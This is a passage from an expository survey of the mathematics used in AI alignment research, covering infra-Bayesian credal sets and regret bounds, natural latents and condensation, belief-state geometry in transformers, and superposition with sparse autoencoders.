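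Randomizing can also raise the guarantee. If the agent wins 1 for guessing the coin correctly, always guessing heads guarantees 0.4 and always guessing tails guarantees 0.3, but guessing at random guarantees 0.5 for every p. The 0.5 guarantee assumes that nothing in the environment can read or influence the agent's random numbers.

Such models have a long history, according to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s entry on imprecise probabilities. Kosoy's thesis illustrates them with Daniel Ellsberg's experiment, in which people pay more for a bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than for one on an urn with an unknown mix, whichever colour they bet on. No single distribution for the unknown urn explains this. If a winning bet pays $100, the expected values of betting on red and on black would sum to $100, so at least one bet would be worth $50 or more, as much as a bet on the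 known urn. But if the share of red balls can be anywhere from 40% to 60%, each bet is worth $40 in the worst case.

### What convex analysis and measure theory add

Convex analysis lets a researcher describe a hypothesis either as a set of distributions or as a rule for pricing bets. On finitely many outcomes, suppose a rule E satisfies four conditions: a bet that pays at least as much as another in every outcome has at least as high a value, the value of two bets combined is at least the sum of their separate values (superadditivity), multiplying the stakes by a positive number multiplies the value by the same number, and adding a sure payment c adds c to the value. Then E is the lower expectation of exactly one credal set, which consists of all distributions P with E_P[f] ≥ E[f] for every bet f.

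The proof uses separating hyperplanes. If a distribution lies outside a closed convex set, some bet is worth less under that distribution than under every distribution in the set. For the coin, p = 0.3 lies outside [0.4, 0.7], and a free bet that pays 1 on heads is worth 0.3 when p = 0.3 but at least 0.4 for every p in the interval.

Infinite histories require measure theory. There are uncountably many infinite sequences of coin tosses, and each one has probability zero for a fair coin, so a table of outcomes cannot represent the distribution. Researchers instead assign probabilities to sets of sequences, and they need a notion of convergence for distributions to define "closed". They also need compactness to ensure a worst case exists. Even for one toss, the open interval 0.4 < p < 0.7 has no smallest member, so a bet on heads would have no minimum expected value.

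### Updating without contradicting the plan

Kosoy and Appel show why a credal set can't be updated in the natural way, by applying Bayes's rule to each distribution in it. They use two environments in which an agent sees a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". In COPY, the agent scores 1 if it matches the coin and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it scores 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it scores 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent doesn't know which environment it is in and assigns no probabilities to them.

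After tails, the agent should say "tails", which helps in COPY and costs nothing in REVERSE HEADS. That leaves two plans:

| Plan | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the coin | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The best plan without randomizing is to always say "tails". If the coin lands heads, Bayes's rule leaves both environments in the set, because both gave heads the same probability. Saying "heads" is now worth 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, and saying "tails" is worth the reverse. The agent becomes indifferent between the two answers and may abandon its plan, which is a failure of dynamic consistency.

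The agent can avoid this by remembering what it would have earned if the coin had landed tails, which contributes 0.5 to its expected reward in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. It must also leave the probability of heads at 0.5 instead of scaling it up to 1. Saying "tails" then gives an expected reward of 0.5 + 0 in COPY and 0.25 + 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS, as in the table, so the agent keeps to its plan.

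Each member of the set is therefore a pair (m, b), where m is a measure that need not sum to 1 and b is the expected reward from histories that didn't happen. The value of f under this pair is m(f) + b. The minimum of m(f) + b over the set is a concave function of f, but it no longer doubles when f doubles, so the duality now matches closed convex sets of pairs with a larger class of concave functionals.

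Kosoy and Appel also allow signed measures, which can give outcomes negative weight. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, a pair with weight −0.2 on heads and b = 0.2 has value 0.2 − 0.2f(heads), which is never negative, so adding it to a pair already in the set can't produce a new worst case. Including every such addition makes sets that always lead to the same choices identical. The negative weights appear only in intermediate steps.

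### Newcomb-like problems

Kosoy and Appel use the name Murphy for the imagined force that picks the worst environment. Murphy picks after seeing the agent's policy, so worst-case reasoning can also represent a predictor.

For Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the hypothesis contains one environment where the predictor expects one-boxing and fills the closed box, and another where it expects two-boxing and leaves the box empty. If the agent contradicts the prediction, it receives an infinite reward, which Kosoy and Appel call Nirvana. Murphy minimizes the agent's reward, so it always picks the environment with the correct prediction. One-boxing is then worth the smaller of $1,000,000 and infinity, and two-boxing the smaller of infinity and $1,000, so the agent takes one box.

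This version of the trick works only for policies that don't randomize. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a later introduction by Brittany Gelb, uses losses instead of rewards. Its part on Newcomb-like problems replaces distributions with contributions, which can sum to less than 1. The missing probability adds no loss, so a Murphy who maximizes loss again avoids contradictions, and the calculation doesn't involve infinity.

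Gelb applies this method to repeated problems, including counterfactual mugging. In one version, a predictor tosses a coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100, and on tails it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that pays earns $4,950 a round on average. An ordinary reinforcement learner learns to refuse, because it takes into account only the $100 it saves each time it refuses.

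The theory recovers the best policy for problems that satisfy a condition called pseudocausality. Roughly, the outcome must not depend on what the agent would do in situations that its own policy makes impossible. Counterfactual mugging satisfies this condition because heads and tails are both possible. Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes violates it. If the agent would take both boxes on seeing the money, the predictor leaves the box empty, and the agent never sees the money. If the predictor sometimes errs, the agent sometimes sees a full box, and the condition holds.

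### Regret bounds for robust bandits

In a robust bandit, which Kosoy first called an imprecise bandit, a hypothesis assigns each arm a credal set of distributions over outcomes. Each round, the learner picks an arm and an adversary picks any distribution from that arm's set. Let V\* be the highest average reward that an agent who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee. The learner's regret after T rounds is TV\* minus its expected total reward.

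In an example from Kosoy's thesis, a city sets its traffic lights each day. The average total number of trips to the beach and the cinema is constant, but the split between them depends on the weather, the films showing and the lights themselves. If the beach road has a red light for 20 seconds in every minute and the cinema road for 40, the average waits are 3.3 and 13.3 seconds. A planner who expects 90% of drivers to choose the beach predicts an average of 4.3 seconds, but it will be 13.3 if everyone goes to the cinema. With 30 seconds of red on each road, the average is 7.5 seconds however people split. These figures leave out cross traffic. The learner has to discover the constant total but doesn't need to predict the split.

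Kosoy proved a regret bound of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, for a class of robust bandits with linear structure. Appel and Kosoy improved the bound's dependence on Z, the dimension of the hypothesis class, from Z² to Z. Their method extends the decision-estimation coefficient, which measures how much reward a learner must give up to distinguish rival models. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023) uses this coefficient to bound regret when each model gives a single distribution. For credal sets, the comparison has to be asymmetric because a coin with p in [0.5, 0.6] fits the hypothesis [0.4, 0.7], but a coin with p in [0.4, 0.7] may not fit the hypothesis [0.5, 0.6].

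They also treat robust reinforcement learning with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps. Their regret bound is of order H√(S³AT), which grows as T^(1/2), while the previous bound grew as T^(2/3). Their upper and lower bounds don't match, but they determine which hypothesis classes allow regret to grow as T raised to a power below 1. Whether any polynomial-time algorithm achieves √T regret growth in this setting is still open.

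For linear bandits, Kosoy and Pathak give a polynomial-time learner with regret of order √T when the arms and the outcomes each form a ball. In a simpler version of their algorithm, the learner keeps an ellipsoid of the arm-outcome combinations it considers possible. For each block of n rounds, it plays the arm whose worst reward within the ellipsoid is highest. If the block's average outcome lies inside the ellipsoid, the regret per round is at most about 1/√n, due to noise. Otherwise, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid, which can happen only about log n times. The total regret is about n log n + T/√n, or about T^(2/3) when n = T^(2/3). The final algorithm improves this to √T by ending a block as soon as the evidence against the ellipsoid is strong enough. Kosoy and Pathak report that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, found this improvement from their notes.

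Small changes make the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it unless P = NP. One such change is to let the outcomes form a simplex, the generalization of a triangle to any number of dimensions. This is a serious limit because the probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes form a simplex. In these NP-hard cases, even an agent that knows the true hypothesis can't efficiently find the best arm. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case where finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard.

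### Pessimism and other objections

Kosoy argues that unlikely disasters won't paralyse such an agent, because it assumes the worst only about what it can't learn. It considers many hypotheses, and some of them limit how likely a disaster is. In Appel and Kosoy's precise version, several hypotheses can be true at once, and a learner with low regret earns about as much as the most favourable true one guarantees. If a coin's chance of heads always stays between 0.52 and 0.6, and the learner's hypotheses include both that interval and [0.4, 0.7], it must eventually earn at least about 0.02 per toss from the heads bet. But if [0.4, 0.7] is its only hypothesis, it will decline the bet forever, even when the chance of heads is 0.55 on every toss.

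Critics also doubt that useful hypotheses can be small enough to compute with, and suspect that they would need almost as much detail as a full description of the world. Kosoy answers that a hypothesis can be a coarse version of the truth. Coarser hypotheses give weaker guarantees, however, and the hypothesis that p lies between 0 and 1, which is always true, guarantees nothing. Regret bounds don't determine how much a coarse hypothesis about a real environment can guarantee, which is an empirical question.

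The texts are hard. Kosoy and Appel warned that the new concepts in their original sequence build on one another and that it can't be read in one sitting. They now recommend Gelb's introduction instead. The papers on bandits are easier to start with because they use only credal sets and the standard vocabulary of regret.

The theory is also far from describing trained networks. No theorem shows that gradient descent produces an infra-Bayesian agent, and Kosoy expects real systems to be approximations at best. In an abstract for the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's late 2025 focus period, "Mathematical Science of AI Safety", she describes a gap between theory and practice, in that theory lacks efficient algorithms that learn sophisticated models.

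Infra-Bayesianism is one part of Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which aims to develop a rigorous theory of intelligent agents as a basis for building aligned ones. Another part addresses naturalized induction, the problem of how an agent can reason about an environment that also computes the agent. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, a 2022 episode of the podcast AXRP, discusses an early version of this work. Kosoy's more recent framework, formal computational realism, grounds an agent's beliefs and goals in objective reality instead of in the agent's own actions and observations. In this framework, objective reality consists of information about computable logical facts.

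### Which chapters of analysis to read

Readers of the bandit papers need to know metric spaces, compactness and continuity from a first analysis course, along with convex sets, separating hyperplanes and the minimax theorem. They also need concentration inequalities, which bound how far an average differs from its expectation. Finite examples require no measure theory, because their credal sets are regions of ordinary space. Gergely and Kōshin, who announced a 2025 course on the learning theory behind the agenda, ask for the skill of a mathematics major but mostly not for knowledge of advanced branches of mathematics.

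The original sequence also requires Borel measures, weak convergence and product spaces. Extending its general theory requires functional analysis, especially the Hahn–Banach theorem, which provides separating hyperplanes in infinite dimensions, and the Riesz representation theorem, which identifies measures with linear functionals. Work on efficient learners depends more on convex optimization and complexity theory. Readers can postpone differentiation of measures and Fourier analysis, which take up much of a graduate analysis course.

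## Information theory in work on abstraction

A coarse hypothesis describes the world with a few quantities and leaves out the rest, as people do when they talk about temperature or health. Temperature and health are latent variables, unobserved quantities that explain observed ones, and most of what people want from an AI system concerns such variables. A system with no counterpart of "healthy" can do little with a request to keep a patient healthy. Researchers who work on abstraction study when such counterparts must exist, so that an AI's concepts can be translated into ours.

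Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that one model's concepts can be translated into another's. For example, one forecaster may predict coin flips by estimating the coin's bias, while another looks up the probability of each sequence in an enormous table. Their forecasts can agree perfectly, though only the first uses the concept of bias. Levine raises the same issue about the Richens–Everitt theorem, since a causal model recovered from an agent's behaviour has to be written in some set of variables, which may not be the ones we use.

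### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latents. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions, each up to a small error ε:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ. With an error term, KL( P(Λ, X₁, X₂) || P(Λ) P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ) ) ≤ ε.
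- Redundancy: either observation alone determines Λ. With an error term, H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε.

The divergence in the mediation condition equals I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the information that X₁ still gives about X₂ once Λ is known. H(Λ | X₁) is the entropy of Λ that remains after seeing X₁. In a gas at equilibrium, temperature roughly meets both conditions. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to estimate the temperature, and the detailed states of two distant chunks are almost independent given the temperature.

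Now suppose somebody flips a coin 1,000 times, and its bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Let X₁ be the first 500 flips and X₂ the last 500. Given the bias, the flips are independent, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. Either half also fixes it to within about 0.02. But the exact bias has infinitely many digits, which no finite number of flips can determine, so its redundancy error is infinite. Alice has to round it, and her choice of rounding trades one error against the other. The approximate errors, in bits (one bit is the entropy of a fair coin), are:

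| Alice's latent | Redundancy error | Mediation error |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the bias is above one half | 0.06 | 2.5 |
| Which tenth of the interval the bias lies in | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| The exact bias | Infinite | 0 |

The two halves share about 3.4 bits of information, and the latent in the first row accounts for only one of those bits. With more flips, Alice can round more finely. If she matches the rounding to the precision of the data, the errors stay about the same size as the number of flips grows, so they become smaller relative to the shared information, which increases.

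Some pairs of observations have no useful natural latent. An exact one exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given that common value. A fair bit and a sensor that reports it correctly 90% of the time have 0.53 bits of mutual information, but no non-constant function of one always equals a function of the other. A constant latent has a mediation error of 0.53 bits. Using the bit itself as the latent removes that error but gives a redundancy error of 0.47 bits, because the sensor's reading doesn't determine the bit.

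### The translation theorem and its errors

Let Λ be Bob's latent and Λ′ be Alice's. If Λ satisfies mediation and Λ′ satisfies redundancy, then Λ nearly determines Λ′:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂).

The proof needs only the chain rule, which splits joint information into successive parts, and the fact that extra information never raises entropy on average:

1. H(Λ′ | Λ) = I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | Λ, X₁), and the last term is at most H(Λ′ | X₁).
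2. I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) is at most I(Λ′, X₂; X₁ | Λ), which equals I(X₂; X₁ | Λ) + I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ, X₂).
3. I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ, X₂) is at most H(Λ′ | X₂).

Adding these gives the bound. Intuitively, both observations contain Λ′, and anything they have in common has to go through Λ.

If Alice's latent is natural, it is therefore approximately a function of any mediating latent Bob might use. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, since X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁, or he could use X₂. If Alice's latent is a function of every mediating latent Bob might use, it must be a function of each observation separately, which is the redundancy condition. When Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each one's latent determines the other's.

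Wentworth and Lorell work out the errors for a coin flipped in two batches of 1,000. Alice's latent is the median of the first batch, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this median, so by their general bound the coin's bias determines it to within about 0.12 bits. That bound counts the larger redundancy error twice. The first batch determines the median exactly, so that batch's error is zero and the inequality above gives 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty about the median given the bias is about 0.04 bits.

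These errors are averages, so they can hide failures on rare events. A yes-or-no concept that applies one time in a thousand has an entropy of only 0.011 bits, so an error of 0.058 bits would allow Bob's latent to contain no information about it. Many concepts that matter for safety, such as "this action will poison the patient", are similarly rare. A useful guarantee would therefore need an error much smaller than the concept's entropy, or a bound on the worst case.

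The theorem proves that a function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists, but the function may be very hard to find or compute. Bob's latent may also contain a great deal that Alice's lacks, so the theorem does not let her understand everything in it.

### Condensation

A single latent shared by two observations is a very simple model of a mind's concepts. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) deals with systems of many latents. Each latent has a scope, the set of observations it helps to explain. *Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) illustrates this with three words. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools, and each word is then one of two from that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". The data contain four bits, one for the topic and one for each choice of word.

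Condensation scores a set of latents by how much somebody must read to answer questions about the data. A question about words 1 and 2 requires reading every latent whose scope includes either word. If each word has its own two-bit latent, the reader must read four bits. The two words contain only three bits of information, because they share a one-bit topic that both latents store. If a separate latent with scope {1, 2, 3} stores the topic instead, the reader needs only three bits. A condensation is perfect when, for every such question, the number of bits read equals the entropy of the answer.

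Eisenstat's agreement theorem shows that two perfect condensations of the same data must organize it alike. Each latent in one is a function of the other's latents with the same scope or a larger one. An approximate version covers condensations with imperfect scores. Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents*, show that agreement between natural latents is a special case. A natural latent becomes a condensation, with at most double the error, if it gets the widest scope and each observation keeps its own latent. Condensation can also handle hierarchies. In their example, 36 points fall into four clusters, which form two groups. A good condensation has separate latents for each cluster's centre, each group's centre and the shape that all the clusters share.

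Abram Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), notes that perfect condensation isn't always possible. One example has two independent fair bits and a third that equals 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. Any two of the three are independent, so sharing a latent between two of them doesn't help, and each bit needs its own one-bit latent. Answering a question about all three then requires three bits of latents, even though the answer contains only two bits of information, because any two of the bits determine the third.

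### Belief states and their geometry

Computational mechanics, which began as a theory of prediction in chaotic systems, asks what an optimal predictor has to remember. Its usual model is a hidden Markov process, which moves at random between hidden states and emits a token with each move. Let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of emitting token x and moving from state i to state j. A predictor's belief state η is a row of probabilities, one for each hidden state. After seeing x, the predictor updates it by Bayes's rule:

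η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (the sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾).

Suppose a process repeats the pattern "0, 1, random bit", and the predictor has no information about where in the pattern the process starts. Before any tokens, each of the three positions has probability 1/3. After "01", the random bit must come next. After "10", the next token is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In all three cases, the next token is 0 with probability 1/2. But the token after that is 0 with probability 1/2 in the first case, 1 in the second and 1/4 in the third, so a predictor that stored only its next-token forecast would do worse one step later.

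With three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one hidden state. Some processes generate infinitely many belief states, which form a fractal. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked for such a fractal inside a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They trained one to predict the output of Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens. They then used linear regression to predict the correct belief state from the 64 numbers in the network's residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to.

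The regression found a two-dimensional subspace in which the activations closely reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when Shai and colleagues fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal did not come from the fitting method.

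A second process is based on two random bits and a third that equals 1 when they differ. Many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token forecast, which makes it possible to distinguish beliefs from forecasts in the network's representations. Distances between those representations matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95 (1 is a perfect linear fit), compared with 0.31 for distances between forecasts. No single layer contained the whole geometry, but the activations of all the layers together did.

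Linear regression could have failed even if the network had predicted perfectly. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand in 2024, which solves the same task without representing the beliefs linearly. In another early follow-up, Keenan Pepper found belief-state geometry in recurrent networks, so the geometry isn't specific to transformers.

These experiments used processes with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, for which researchers can calculate the correct belief states. In natural language, a belief state would have far more dimensions than the residual stream, so the network would have to compress it. Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the network computes its beliefs by anything like Bayes's rule. The translation problem also arises again, because infinitely many hidden Markov processes can produce the same data. Shai and colleagues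 suggest that networks learn beliefs about a minimal one.

### Selection theorems and the good regulator

These experiments are based on the reasoning that systems under pressure to predict accurately should have a particular structure. Results that infer a structure from a pressure in this way are called selection theorems. The best known is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970 in a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system."

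In their set-up, a regulator sees the system's state S and chooses a response R, and the two together produce an outcome Z. The regulator tries to minimize the entropy H(Z), as a thermostat does by keeping a room at a steady temperature. According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator's response is a function of the state. If a regulator picked at random between responses with different outcomes in a given state, it could do at least as well by always using one of them there, because entropy is concave. If the outcomes were the same, the randomness would be an unnecessary complication.

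A function from states to responses is much less than the title claims. Even a regulator that always gives the same response qualifies, if that response is optimal. The regulator sees the whole state, so it has nothing to infer. Low entropy only means that the outcome is predictable, so a house that is always freezing counts as well regulated.

John Wentworth published a repaired version of the good regulator theorem in 2021. In his version, the regulator sees only partial evidence X about the system S, stores a memory M, and later learns which of many tasks it has to perform. For example, a gardener might read one of three weather reports, which imply a 10%, 30% or 70% chance of frost. Frost would do $100 of damage to uncovered plants. If covering them always costs $50, the gardener only has to remember whether the chance of frost is above 50%, and can forget the difference between the first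 two reports. If the cost may later turn out to be $20, the gardener must remember that difference too. If covering could cost any amount up to $100, the gardener must remember the difference between any two reports that imply different chances of frost.

If the possible tasks are varied enough, an optimal regulator's memory M must contain the full posterior distribution P(S | X). This requirement corresponds to the equality case of the data processing inequality. When M depends on S only through X, I(S; M) ≤ I(S; X), with equality exactly when M preserves the posterior. The optimal regulator can therefore discard only those details of X that don't affect the posterior.

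This is a better reason to expect models inside capable systems, though it still assumes perfect performance. A gardener who accepts small losses could treat chances of 30% and 31% as the same. The theorem also does not specify the memory's format, so a scrambled code for the posterior that no human could read would still satisfy it. The linear geometry that Shai and colleagues found is therefore evidence about gradient descent that no selection theorem of this kind provides.

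### Evidence from outside toy cases

Wentworth and Lorell argue that concepts converge in practice. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, which suggests that they have already picked out the likely meanings. Researchers find human-interpretable structure in neural networks and can often merge separate networks. In 2024, Huh and colleagues found signs that different networks converge on common representations. Natural latents could explain this convergence, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates and the largest that is redundant. Systems with limited bandwidth, or with inputs that sometimes fail, would have reasons to represent it.

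Networks might converge only because they share an architecture and learn from similar human writing, and their similarity doesn't establish that the shared variables satisfy mediation or redundancy. A stricter test would estimate the mediation and redundancy errors for a particular concept in two networks, then compare the theorem's bound with how well one representation predicts the other.

The theories' conditions are hard to check on real data. Kirchner used condensation's score to compare ways of extracting features from small transformers and GPT-2 small, an early language model. One method, a sparse autoencoder, learns features that are active on few inputs. On artificial data with planted concepts, it closed 86% of the gap between the score for storing every token separately and the ideal score. It also beat the alternatives on the opening words of children's stories. On random passages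 from the web, no method improved on separate storage by more than about 0.1 bits. Kirchner took token positions as the observations, so the web result may reflect that choice rather than a lack of shared concepts. He notes that he didn't test the agreement theorem, which would require comparing two independently trained sets of features.

Eisenstat is cautious too. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), he asks for examples less artificial than his own, which sums rolls of biased dice. He suspects the colours at different points of a visual scene don't satisfy even a relaxed form of one of his strongest conditions. A tree and its branches, for example, are close in scale, so evidence about one is hard to separate from evidence about the other. For random walks, he expects a weaker correspondence, in which a few latents in one description together determine each latent in another.

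A theorem in *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) applies more directly to language models. If the context nearly determines every latent concept and the possible outputs are varied enough, a model's representation is approximately a linear mixture of the concepts' log-probabilities. The first condition resembles redundancy, and it fails when the text is ambiguous, as the opening of a story usually is.

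There is some evidence against a unique internal structure. The Vector Institute's *Vector researchers advance generative AI, responsible AI, and scientific discovery* (2026) summarizes a paper which found that very different circuits inside one language model can carry out the same task. This doesn't contradict the translation theorem, because different circuits can compute the same variable. But it means that researchers who hope for convergence should look for it first in what a network represents, and then in how it computes.

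### How much information theory a newcomer needs

Newcomers to this work need entropy, conditional mutual information, the chain rules and the data processing inequality, all of which are covered in the opening chapters of a standard textbook. They also need Markov chains and the conditional independence rules for Bayesian networks. Deriving the three-step proof above without help is a good test of readiness. Readers of the belief-state experiments should also know hidden Markov models and linear regression.

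Algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in a string by the length of the shortest program that prints it, is optional, though it matters for the version of condensation that uses strings instead of random variables. Coding theorems for noisy channels take up a large part of most courses but hardly appear in this work. People who want to extend the results need more practice with approximate independence, where small errors accumulate. Wentworth and Lorell's bound worsens as the number of observations grows, so they group 1,000 rolls of a die into two batches of 500 before applying it. Extending computational mechanics also takes some ergodic theory and rate-distortion theory, which studies how much accuracy a predictor loses when it compresses its memory.

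## Linear algebra and high-dimensional geometry in interpretability

Shai and colleagues found belief states inside a transformer using only linear regression, but they already knew which numbers to look for. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what trained networks represent and compute, usually don't know this in advance. They look for features, which are properties of the input that a network may represent in its activations. A language model seems to represent millions of features, yet each of its layers has only thousands of dimensions.

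If each feature had its own neuron (one coordinate of a layer), people could read a network one neuron at a time. But in language models, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) points to a parallel in the brain, where a neuron known for responding to pictures of Jennifer Aniston also responded to her co-star Lisa Kudrow.

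According to the superposition hypothesis, each feature i has a direction fᵢ in the space of activations, and an activation vector is a sum

y = x₁f₁ + x₂f₂ + … + xₘfₘ,

where xᵢ is the strength of feature i. The directions are only nearly orthogonal, so features interfere with one another, but the interference stays small as long as few of them are active at once.

### More directions than dimensions

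An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. For any ε between 0 and 1, it contains e^(cε²n) unit vectors whose pairwise inner products all lie between −ε and ε, where c is a positive constant.

The proof uses N random vectors whose entries are each 1/√n or −1/√n. The inner product of two of them is an average of n random signs, which falls outside the allowed range with probability at most 2e^(−ε²n/2). There are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so when N is at most e^(ε²n/4), some choice of N vectors keeps every pair within the range. In 4,096 dimensions, this guarantees more than 10¹⁷ directions for ε = 0.2, but only about 28,000 for ε = 0.1.

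A simple example has five features in a plane, represented by unit vectors f₁ to f₅ that point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring vectors are 72° apart and have inner product 0.31, while the other pairs are 144° apart and have inner product −0.81. If neighbouring features 1 and 2 are active with strength 1, then y = f₁ + f₂, and reading feature 1 by taking the inner product of y with f₁ gives 1.31 instead of 1. The readings for the three inactive features are −0.5, −0.5 and −1.62, and a ReLU sets all three to zero.

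The pentagon fails when features 1 and 3 are both active, because f₁ + f₃ equals 0.62f₂. Feature 2 alone at strength 0.62 produces the same activation, so no method of reading the activation can distinguish the two cases.

### A toy model of superposition

Room for extra features doesn't guarantee that training will use it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress m features into n numbers and recover them:

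x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The columns of W are the feature directions. Each xᵢ is often zero and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the average of the loss

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

When a network has two dimensions to represent five features of varying importance, the number it represents depends on how sparse the features are. If the features are always active, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and does not represent the rest. If each feature is zero 80% of the time, the network represents the four most important as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

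A calculation with two equally important features and one dimension shows why sparsity matters. Let each feature be active with probability p. The network can store one feature perfectly and always output the mean of the other, for a loss of p/3 − p²/4, or it can store them in opposite directions, W = (1, −1), with no bias. In the second case, the ReLU removes all interference unless both features are active, and the loss is p²/3. Storing both features gives the lower loss when p is below 4/7. At p = 0.1, the loss is 0.003, compared with 0.031 for storing only one. Without the ReLU, storing more features than the network has dimensions would never reduce the loss.

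When all features are equally important and sparse, their directions form regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues measured what fraction of a dimension each feature gets, and found clusters at 3/4 (tetrahedra), 2/3 (triangles), 1/2 (opposite pairs), 2/5 (pentagons) and 3/8 (square antiprisms). Many of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, which is to arrange electric charges on a sphere so that their energy is as low as possible. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this regularity is partly specific to the toy model. Real features differ in importance and often occur together, and some can't be described by a single direction.

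### Compressed sensing

Compressed sensing is the study of how to recover a sparse vector from fewer measurements than it has entries. A vector is s-sparse if at most s of its entries are nonzero. Let Φ be the matrix whose columns are the feature directions, so that y = Φx. It has the restricted isometry property of order k, with distortion δ, if

(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Φx‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖²

for every k-sparse x. In other words, Φ nearly preserves the length of every sufficiently sparse vector.

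Emmanuel Candès proved the main theorem, and Tony Cai and Anru Zhang later found the sharp constant. If Φ has this property of order 2s with δ below 1/√2, then every s-sparse x is the unique solution of the problem

minimize Σ|zᵢ| subject to Φz = Φx.

A random Gaussian matrix, suitably scaled, has the property with high probability once n exceeds a constant times s log(m/s).

The order has to be 2s because two s-sparse vectors can differ in as many as 2s entries. If both produced the same activation, Φ would send their difference to zero. In the pentagon, Φ sends (1, −0.62, 1, 0, 0) to zero, so features 1 and 3 at strength 1 produce the same activation as feature 2 at strength 0.62. Minimizing the sum of strengths gives the wrong answer when features 1 and 3 are the active ones, because feature 2 alone has a smaller sum.

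The number of dimensions needed for recovery, roughly s log(m/s), grows slowly with the total number of features, m. It is about 216 for 20 active features out of a million, and about 230 for 20 out of two million. It grows much faster with the number of active features, s. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) notes that recovery by this method fails sharply below roughly this number of dimensions.

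Ivanitskiy and colleagues ask when one matrix multiplication and a ReLU, as in the toy model, can identify which features are active, since a network layer doesn't solve a minimization problem to read its features. They assume each feature is either 0 or 1. When the directions of m features are spread as well as possible in n dimensions, their overlaps are typically about 1/√n. In the worst case, the interference from s active features adds up to s/√n, so s can grow only like √n. When the active features are random, positive and negative interference largely cancel, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that s can grow like n/log m. Ignoring constants, a layer with 4,096 dimensions and a million features could handle about 300 random active features, but only about 64 in the worst case.

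### Dictionary learning and sparse autoencoders

All these results assume that Φ is known. Researchers can record a trained network's activations, but they have to infer the feature directions and strengths together, a problem called dictionary learning. Without sparsity it has no unique solution, because the strengths can be adjusted to cancel a rotation of the directions. Levine cites theorems showing that the dictionary is unique, up to the order and scale of its columns, if the strengths are exactly sparse and the sets of active features are varied enough. Features in real networks violate these conditions because they tend to occur together.

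A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, attempts dictionary learning by gradient descent. It turns an activation y into a list of strengths and then reconstructs y from them:

z = ReLU(Ey + b), ŷ = Dz + c.

The columns of D, usually scaled to length 1, are its estimates of the feature directions. In the standard version, training minimizes the average of

‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|,

where a larger λ makes z sparser. An SAE for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model with 2,304 dimensions per layer, may have 73,728 units, one for each column of D.

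SAEs distort features in several known ways. For example, a unit for mathematics in a small SAE may split into units for algebra and geometry in a larger one. Such splitting is often harmless, since people can still recognize the parts.

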